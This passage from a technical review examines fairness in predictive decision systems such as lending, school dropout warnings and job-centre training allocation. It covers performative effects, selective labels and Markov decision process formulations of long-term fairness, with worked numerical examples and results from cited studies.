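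With outcomes for all applicants, retraining would set the weight to 0, because short files are more common and a positive weight underestimates their chance of repaying. The lender would then accept everyone. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only people with long files and observes that they all repay. Retraining on those records raises the weight to 3, which gives long files a 95% chance of repaying and short files 5%. This is as far from the correct model as the limits on the weight allow, and the lender permanently rejects 90% of its good applicants. The proof uses a deliberately crude model that can't predict that everyone repays. It shows that retraining on accepted applicants has no general guarantee, but not how often it fails this badly.

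As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues use the observed outcomes of accepted applicants and a pessimistic loss for rejected applicants, based on a range of possible repayment rates. They derive the range by assuming a limit on how quickly the repayment rate can change with applicants' features. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants with a score of 650 repay, and the lender assumes that the repayment rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score. A rejected applicant with a score of 600 then has a 70% to 90% chance of repaying. The ranges can narrow as the lender accepts more kinds of people over time.

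This robust retraining may not converge, but it eventually stays within a fixed distance of the model that full information would produce. If εβ/γ is 0.5, that distance is twice the largest error that missing outcomes can cause in one round. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds and a penalty for violating demographic parity, the method came closer to the full-information model than the alternatives tested, including retraining on accepted applicants alone. The loss barely changed when the researchers set the assumed speed of change 50% too high or too low.

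However, a lender that uses a strict cutoff can't learn this speed from accepted applicants. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants, so some exploration is still useful. Their guarantee also depends on the convergence condition, which a sharp accept-or-reject cutoff can violate if people respond to the decision itself.

### Effects in deployed systems

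These results depend on how strongly predictions affect outcomes, and few studies have measured this effect in deployed systems. Wisconsin's public schools provide one of the best-documented cases. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school pupil's risk of dropping out, in the hope that teachers would help those at high risk. If the help worked, fewer of these pupils would drop out than the system had predicted.

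*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. Its accuracy is not a sign of success, because highly effective help would have made many of the warnings look wrong. It is also hard to tell why the effect was so small because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did.

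Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that Wisconsin is so segregated that data on whole schools or districts would predict dropout as reliably as data on individual pupils. In the conference version of the study, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) question whether individual predictions add much where inequality drives the outcome. Funding struggling schools could reach the same pupils without individual scores.

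Many job centres predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and use the predictions to allocate training. Zezulka and Genin simulated such policies on Swiss records from 2003, with 32,148 people in the test data. The table shows the results when people at highest risk choose first and each person gets the available programme that should help them most.

| Long-term unemployment | Women | Men | Gap |
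|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Scores without a fairness constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Scores with equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| No constraint, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal opportunity, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Women had a higher risk, so unconstrained scores gave them more places in effective programmes. The constraint made women's scores more like men's and moved some of those places to men. At the original number of places, the difference is about half a point for each sex, and Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the programmes' estimated effects. With five times as many places, the constraint leaves a gap more than three times as large.

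They also tested a policy modelled on an Austrian proposal, which prioritises people at medium risk on the grounds that training is wasted on those at high risk. It reduced unemployment no more than serving the people at highest risk first, and left a slightly larger gap between women and men. Choosing the best programme for each person mattered more. With the original number of places, it cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with random assignment.

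*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review completed in December 2025, describes how medical models that predict whether a patient will die may make their own predictions come true. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% risk of death, although 30 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, all 100 die, and the model appears from the records to have underestimated the risk. If the model overestimates the risk mainly in group B, a fairness audit based on those records would miss the error. The review explains the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. A hospital could look for it by comparing these patients with similar ones whose treatment continued.

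### Whether anyone can know the distribution map

A practical objection to the theory is that no lender knows D(θ). Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, confirm that if the population could respond in any way, a lender cannot tell from records collected before deployment which model will do well after it.

Partial knowledge can be enough, though. Suppose that labelling an applicant as risky raises their chance of default from p to 0.8p + 0.2, for instance through a higher interest rate, and doesn't affect other applicants. If 500 of the 1,000 people whom a model would label as risky defaulted in the old records, 600 would default after deployment. The lender can make this calculation for any model it is considering and choose the one with the fewest errors after deployment. Kirev and colleagues prove that this method works for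 linear responses like this one, and extend the result to cases where the lender knows the response only approximately.

Zezulka and Genin make their forecasts in a similar way, keeping the estimated outcome for each kind of person in each programme fixed and changing only who gets a place. If training cuts someone's risk from 50% to 38%, raising their chance of a place from 10% to 40% lowers their overall risk from 48.8% to 45.2%. The calculation requires that the records contain everything relevant that caseworkers knew, that similar people received each programme in the past, and that a programme's effects don't change when more people take part. A job-search course that only helps participants get ahead of other applicants would fail the last condition.

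The lender can reach a stable model without knowing the map by retraining repeatedly. Finding the optimal model is harder. When A's forecast is 80% and 80% repay, the lender can't tell from that year's records that cheaper loans would raise repayment to 90%. In earlier years, repayment rose from 60% to 70% when the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, which suggests that cheaper loans help, but a recovering economy could have caused the same rise. The lender could separate the two explanations by offering different interest rates to randomly chosen applicants in the same month.

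However, the results of a small trial may not hold in a wider rollout. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model that a job centre tests in one region before using it across the country. People in the trial may behave in ways that confirm the model's predictions, while the wider population behaves in ways that contradict them. Using German employment records, Rodemann and colleagues show that their guarantee on the model's error weakens as the centre assigns more people to training based on its predictions. In general, users can be less sure of what they have learned about a population when the model changes that population more.

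### Whether stability has any ethical value

One practical benefit of stability is that fairness rates measured under the current model remain valid for next year's applicants, provided nothing else shifts the data. Performative effects would otherwise undermine the test, because replacing the model can change the applicants. When the model is stable, retraining gives the lender no reason to replace it.

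But it does not show whether those rates are acceptable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable if the data collected under its own deployment cannot show that it is suboptimal. It also proves that models are close to stable if they are accurate on average within many overlapping subgroups, even after deployment. Checking accuracy in more subgroups would therefore not have exposed the problem in the loan example, where the forecasts of 80% and 60% are both correct and B's higher interest rates cause half the gap.

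To reduce that gap, the lender could separate its prices from its forecasts. 70% of B would repay if the lender charged them the interest rate that goes with a forecast of 80%. An accurate forecast would then be 70%, and the gap in repayment would be 10 points instead of 20. Because that rate is meant for safer borrowers, the lender would have to accept a lower profit on some of those loans or charge everyone slightly more.

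## Fairness measured over a sequence of decisions

A lender that charges group B less than its forecasts justify loses some profit this year. It may recover the loss if borrowers with cheaper loans build better records and return as safer customers. To compare the loss with the possible gain, the lender has to evaluate a sequence of decisions, which researchers usually model as a Markov decision process.

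### Lending as a Markov decision process

In lending, the process has four parts:

- the state, which is the distribution of credit scores in each group
- the action, which is the decision rule the lender uses this year
- the transitions, which give the probability of each possible state next year, given this year's state and action
- the reward, which is this year's profit

"Markov" means that next year's state depends only on this year's state and action. A default two years ago matters only through the mark it left on the borrower's score. The lender's policy is now a plan that picks an action in every state, and the best policy maximises

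r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first year's reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a loan loses 0.5 on average today but lets the borrower qualify for a second loan that earns 0.8 next year. With γ = 0.9 the first loan is worth −0.5 + 0.72 = 0.22, so the lender makes it. With γ = 0.5 it is worth −0.1, and the lender refuses.

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) uses the same structure for individual applicants and adds a second reward, the benefit to the applicant. In its lending model, the bank's reward is its profit minus a deduction for risk, and the applicant's benefit is getting a loan. A refusal can make the applicant riskier to lend to later, for instance because they borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank maximises its own reward, subject to a fairness constraint on the applicants' benefits.

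### Four meanings of long-term fairness

Researchers disagree about what that constraint should be. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, meaning they would repay. In either group, next year's qualified share is half of this year's, plus 10 percentage points, plus 0.4 points for each percentage point of the group that gets a loan. Four criteria are then possible:

- Parity at every step: the groups have equal acceptance rates each year.
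- Parity of accumulated benefit, which Wen and colleagues use: the groups receive equally many loans per person over the whole period.
- Qualification gain parity, from Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*: the expected total change in qualification is the same in both groups.
- Parity in the steady state: the groups are equally qualified once their shares have stopped changing.

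| Share of each group that gets a loan | Loans per 100 people in two years | Change in qualified share in two years | Qualified share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of A and B every year | A 150, B 150 | A 0, B +30 points | A 80%, B 80% |
| 75% of A and 25% of B every year | A 150, B 50 | A 0, B 0 | A 80%, B 40% |
| A 50% then 100%, B 100% then 50%, repeating | A 150, B 150 | A +5, B +25 points | Each alternates between 73% and 87% |
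| 75% of A; 100% of B for one year, then 75% | A 150, B 175 | A 0, B +35 points | A 80%, B 80% |

Lending to 75% of both groups satisfies every criterion except qualification gain parity, because B gains more than A as it catches up. Lending to 75% of A and 25% of B satisfies only qualification gain parity, because the groups stay 40 points apart forever. The alternating policy equalises loans over each two-year cycle, but someone in A who applies only in the first year is half as likely to get a loan as someone in B who does the same. The last policy is fair only in its steady state.

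Lear and Zhang correct for unequal starting points by adding the initial gap to the gains, as if both groups had once been equally qualified. With this correction, the second policy fails by 40 points.

Equal treatment can also lead to an unequal steady state. If each percentage point of lending raised B's qualified share by only 0.3 points, lending to 75% of both groups would leave 80% of A and 65% of B qualified. To bring B up to 80%, the lender would have to accept everyone in B indefinitely. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) proposes a test for this kind of inequality, which comes from the environment rather than the policy, by comparing what happens to members of different groups who are in the same state and receive the same decision.

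Lear and Zhang divide the difference in qualification gains into three parts: the immediate effect of decisions, the delayed effect of earlier decisions on the states people are in now, and the change that would have occurred if the lender had approved nobody. In their lending simulations, training reduced the immediate part more than the delayed part.

They also compare their criterion with benefit fairness, under which people who would gain equally from a loan have an equal chance of getting one. Suppose a loan would raise the scores of 60% of A and 30% of B by 10 points and leave the other scores unchanged. Lending to exactly those who would gain satisfies benefit fairness, but raises A's average score by 6 points and B's by 3. The two criteria agree if the groups are equally likely to benefit.

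### How long fair learning can take

A lender that doesn't know the transitions can use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) requires the program to be fair while it learns, which means it may never choose an action with higher probability than another action that has a higher long-term reward. Until the program knows which of two actions is better, it must therefore choose them with equal probability.

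A program that chooses actions at random can take extremely long to reach some states. In one example, each state in a chain offers two actions, one that moves the program a step forward and one that sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which might give 1. Choosing at random, the program needs 1,022 steps on average to reach the end of a 10-state chain and about a million for 20 states. An unconstrained program could reach the end of the 20-state chain in 19 steps by always trying the same action.

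Jabbari and colleagues then relax the rule so that the program may favour an action that is only slightly worse. Learning time no longer grows exponentially with the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so fair learning can take longer when the lender gives more weight to the future. With two actions, this exponential factor is about a thousand when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99.

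These are worst cases, and the rule is unusual because it compares actions by their value to the institution and ignores groups. It also rules out giving the benefit of the doubt to applicants whose quality is uncertain, a practice that had increased diversity in hiring. Jabbari and colleagues chose a strict rule because an algorithm allowed to be unfair while learning could badly mistreat the people it learns from, and it might never finish learning.

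### Planning with known and unknown transitions

If the lender knows the transitions, Wen and colleagues can find the best policy exactly. Their unknowns are the shares of time that applicants spend in each state while receiving each decision. Profit and the difference in accumulated benefit between groups are both weighted sums of these shares, so a linear programme can maximise profit while keeping the difference at zero. The method requires a finite number of states and fixed group membership. The solution may randomise decisions, because sometimes no deterministic policy is both fair and optimal.

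They tested the approach in a simulation based on FICO scores, using a related algorithm that can handle more states. They limited the difference in accumulated loans to 0.10.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that assumes a fixed population | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that allows for changes | 10.40 | 0.10 |
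| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Using any constraint produced most of the improvement. Allowing for changes in the population removed the remaining violation with almost no loss in performance. For equal opportunity, the constraint that assumed a fixed population already came within 0.01 of the limit. Wen and colleagues chose the parameters that govern how the population changes by hand, so the simulation doesn't show how large the benefit would be for a real lender.

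When the transitions are unknown, the proposed method starts with the policy in the last row, which is fair however the population behaves. The lender uses it until there is enough data to estimate the transitions, then switches to the best fair policy under those estimates. With ten states, five rounds per applicant, rewards of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula behind the guarantee requires more than 100 billion applicants in the first phase, even if that phase covers all states and decisions evenly. A real lender would probably need far fewer, but the formula doesn't guarantee that fewer are enough.

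Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, obtain tighter bounds and allow continuous states. Their algorithm learns during deployment, and they measure its shortfall against the best policy in both prediction loss and accumulated unfairness. Both shortfalls grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the upper limit on the average shortfall per episode falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many episodes.

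The proof assumes that transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues used a neural network to estimate suitable features beforehand. An episode is a run of several rounds, after which the process starts again, so if each round is a year and an episode has ten rounds, 100 episodes take 1,000 years. Yin and colleagues also tried a standard deep learning method that has no such guarantee, to see whether an algorithm could learn to give up short-term performance for a better long-run outcome.

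### Steering towards a fair steady state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, separate learning about the world from choosing a policy. They first estimate the causal mechanisms that produce the transitions. Suppose 80% of applicants in one score band would repay, and the lender accepts half of them. Repaying moves a borrower up a band half the time, defaulting always moves them down, and rejection changes nothing. Then

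- chance of moving up: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%
- chance of moving down: 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

If the lender accepted everyone, these chances would double to 40% and 20%. The lender can calculate this without trying the new policy, provided that repayment and its effect on scores stay the same. Elliot Creager and colleagues proposed causal models for fairness in changing systems in 2020. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, they used a causal estimator to deal with missing labels, but analysed changes over only one round.

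Rateike and colleagues then search for a single fixed policy whose steady state is fair. They rely on a theorem about Markov chains, under which a population converges to the same steady state from any starting point if people can eventually move from any score to any other and scores don't move in a fixed cycle. In the earlier example, if a lender keeps lending to 75% of a group, the share who are qualified settles at 80%, whether it starts at 40% or 90%.

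In simulations based on FICO scores, their policy reached the same distribution from each of ten random starting points. It was about as fair as a model that the lender retrained at every step with a fairness constraint, and almost as profitable as one retrained for profit alone. The retrained fair model achieved fairness by lending to everyone.

For about the first 40 steps of another simulation, a policy designed to maximise the population's ability to repay was fairer than one designed for equal opportunity, but it then became highly unfair. If each step were a year, someone comparing the two policies' fairness after ten years would have chosen the wrong one.

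In the conference version, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) show that subsidies can make a policy fair in the short term as well. They distinguish interventions that change the path to the steady state from those that change the steady state itself. In the earlier example, a one-off grant that raised B's qualified share from 40% to 80% would make the groups equal at once, and lending to 75% of both would keep them equal. But if loans helped B less, at 0.3 points instead of 0.4, B's share would fall to 72.5% a year after the grant and eventually to 65%. Closing that gap permanently would require changing how much loans help B.

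### Learning without the outcomes of rejected applicants

Most of these methods assume that the lender learns every applicant's label. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* removes this assumption and shows why a lender can't measure fairness using only the applicants it accepted. The measured equal opportunity gap would always be zero, because the acceptance rate among accepted repayers is 100% in every group.

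The proposed algorithm, SELLF, predicts the missing labels. If it predicts badly for rejected applicants, the measured gap is wrong, and the error distorts the estimate more for a group with more rejections. Suppose the predictions understate the qualified share of rejected applicants by 10 points in both groups. If the lender rejects 40% of A and 60% of B, the estimated qualified share is four points too low for A and six for B, which adds two points to A's apparent lead. SELLF therefore limits both the measured gap and an upper bound on the prediction error. It also discourages policies that make accepted and rejected applicants too different, since the labels of accepted applicants would then be little help in predicting the rest.

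In the lending simulation, each algorithm started with a balance of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Gap in true positive rates | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Fairness method using accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| The same method with all true labels | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The fairness method without the missing labels was hardly fairer than maximising profit. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but its profit was about 60% lower (246 instead of 625). It was less successful in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the groups equally qualified. SELLF left a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the algorithm that maximised reward, and no method met the limit of 0.05. Decisions had less influence there because qualification depended heavily on where students started.

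SELLF needs every kind of applicant to have had some chance of acceptance, and was trained on 500,000 simulated decisions. The researchers suggest adapting it to historical data, because learning through live decisions may be infeasible when the stakes are high.

### The price of fairness in the short and long term

The lost profit in that simulation raises the question of how much profit a lender must give up to be fair. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) define the price of fairness as the worst-case share of its best possible profit that a lender loses by being fair. Their criterion requires the groups' average scores to differ by at most α after the lender's decisions have taken effect.

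In a single round, the price can be close to 100% even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 990 in each have the same low scores. The other ten score 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, so the averages differ by 0.003. Only loans to the ten people at 0.9 would be profitable. Loans to anyone else would lose money and lower the borrowers' scores. Lending to the ten would raise A's average and widen the gap, so if α is 0.003, a lender that avoids harmful loans can't lend to anyone and loses its entire profit.

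Jabbari and Wang prove that, over many rounds, the fairness constraint can cost the lender little if the lender invests in people whose scores a loan is expected to raise, even when it loses money on them at first. Suppose an applicant costs the lender 0.5 a year for four years and then earns it 0.9 a year. The lender is still 0.2 behind after six years but 0.7 ahead after seven. A patient enough lender would make these loans even without a fairness constraint, so the constraint costs it little. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) similarly found that fairness and utility conflicted over a short horizon and aligned over a long one when the dynamics were known.

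The proof's assumptions are demanding. Let β be the minimum lead that A has in average score from people whom loans are expected to help. Each of these people must have a chance of default no greater than β divided by the product of a large constant and the maximum score. If β is 10, the maximum is 100 and the constant is 10, that chance is at most 1%. A lender would lose money on such a safe borrower only if a default cost it more than 99 times what a repayment earned. If a default costs four times as much, as in the earlier lending example, all these borrowers are profitable and there is nobody left to invest in. The policy also drops anyone who defaults once, and the theorem guarantees only that the gap in average scores shrinks by more than β/2, which is five points here.

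A second version of the theorem relies on weaker assumptions, but in it the lender can observe several loans to each person before their score changes. Jabbari and Wang's simulation is better evidence about riskier borrowers, because the chance of success in it rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the score increases. With a million simulated people and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised each round's profit.

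### Whether these methods can leave the simulator

The main practical obstacle is that lenders rarely know the transitions. Rateike and colleagues note that few datasets for fairness research follow people over time, and that relying on experts' assumptions can lead to confirmation bias. Models of a single round already depend heavily on their assumptions, and over a longer horizon small errors can build up. Suppose the lender believes that each percentage point of lending raises B's qualified share by 0.4 points, but the true figure is 0.3 points. If it lends to 75% of B, its forecast is 7.5 points too high after one year and 15 points too high in the long run.

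Reinforcement learning avoids having to assume the transitions, but it needs a lot of data, and Gohar and colleagues consider it unsuitable for many real settings. Rateike and colleagues point out that datasets typically record reoffending after two years and graduation after three to six, while loans can run for 30. A policy that learned from each result would update only every few years, and each update could change the decision for people whose circumstances had stayed the same. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) report in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that reinforcement learning remains largely experimental even in online recommendation, where feedback arrives quickly.

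The ethical objection to a long-term criterion is that it can offset one person's loss with another person's gain. Suppose a lender accepts 75% of applicants from group A every year, but 65% from group B for ten years and 85% for the next ten. Accumulated benefit is equal over the 20 years, yet the members of B who needed a loan in the first decade are not the ones who gain in the second. Limiting the gap between groups in every round prevents this, but may also prevent investments that would help B later. The case for a long-term criterion is therefore strongest when the same people return repeatedly, and weakest for decisions such as bail or a first mortgage, which may affect someone only once.

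One alternative to experimenting is to estimate the transitions from existing records, as Rateike and colleagues do. These records can come from another lender if scores respond to repayment in the same way. The researchers can then examine a policy's effects at every step before anyone uses it, and reject one that would treat a group badly for the first 40 steps. This works only if the old records include enough of the decisions the new policy would make.

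A partial model may also be enough. *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (2022) proposes policies that require knowledge only of the long-term effects of decisions and the population's feedback on them, not a full account of how people change. A lender might know from experience what repayment rate a group eventually reaches under different acceptance rates, without knowing how each borrower's score moves from year to year. It could choose an acceptance rate that is fair in the long run, but would know less about what happened to borrowers in the meantime.

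A lender can also introduce a policy in stages and compare the results of each stage with its forecast. In the example with the wrong estimate for B, the lender would expect 60% of B to be qualified after the first year, but the true share would be 52.5%. A random sample of 1,000 people from B has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably reveal the mistake before the gap doubled. The lender would need to make exploratory loans so that the sample included people it would normally reject.
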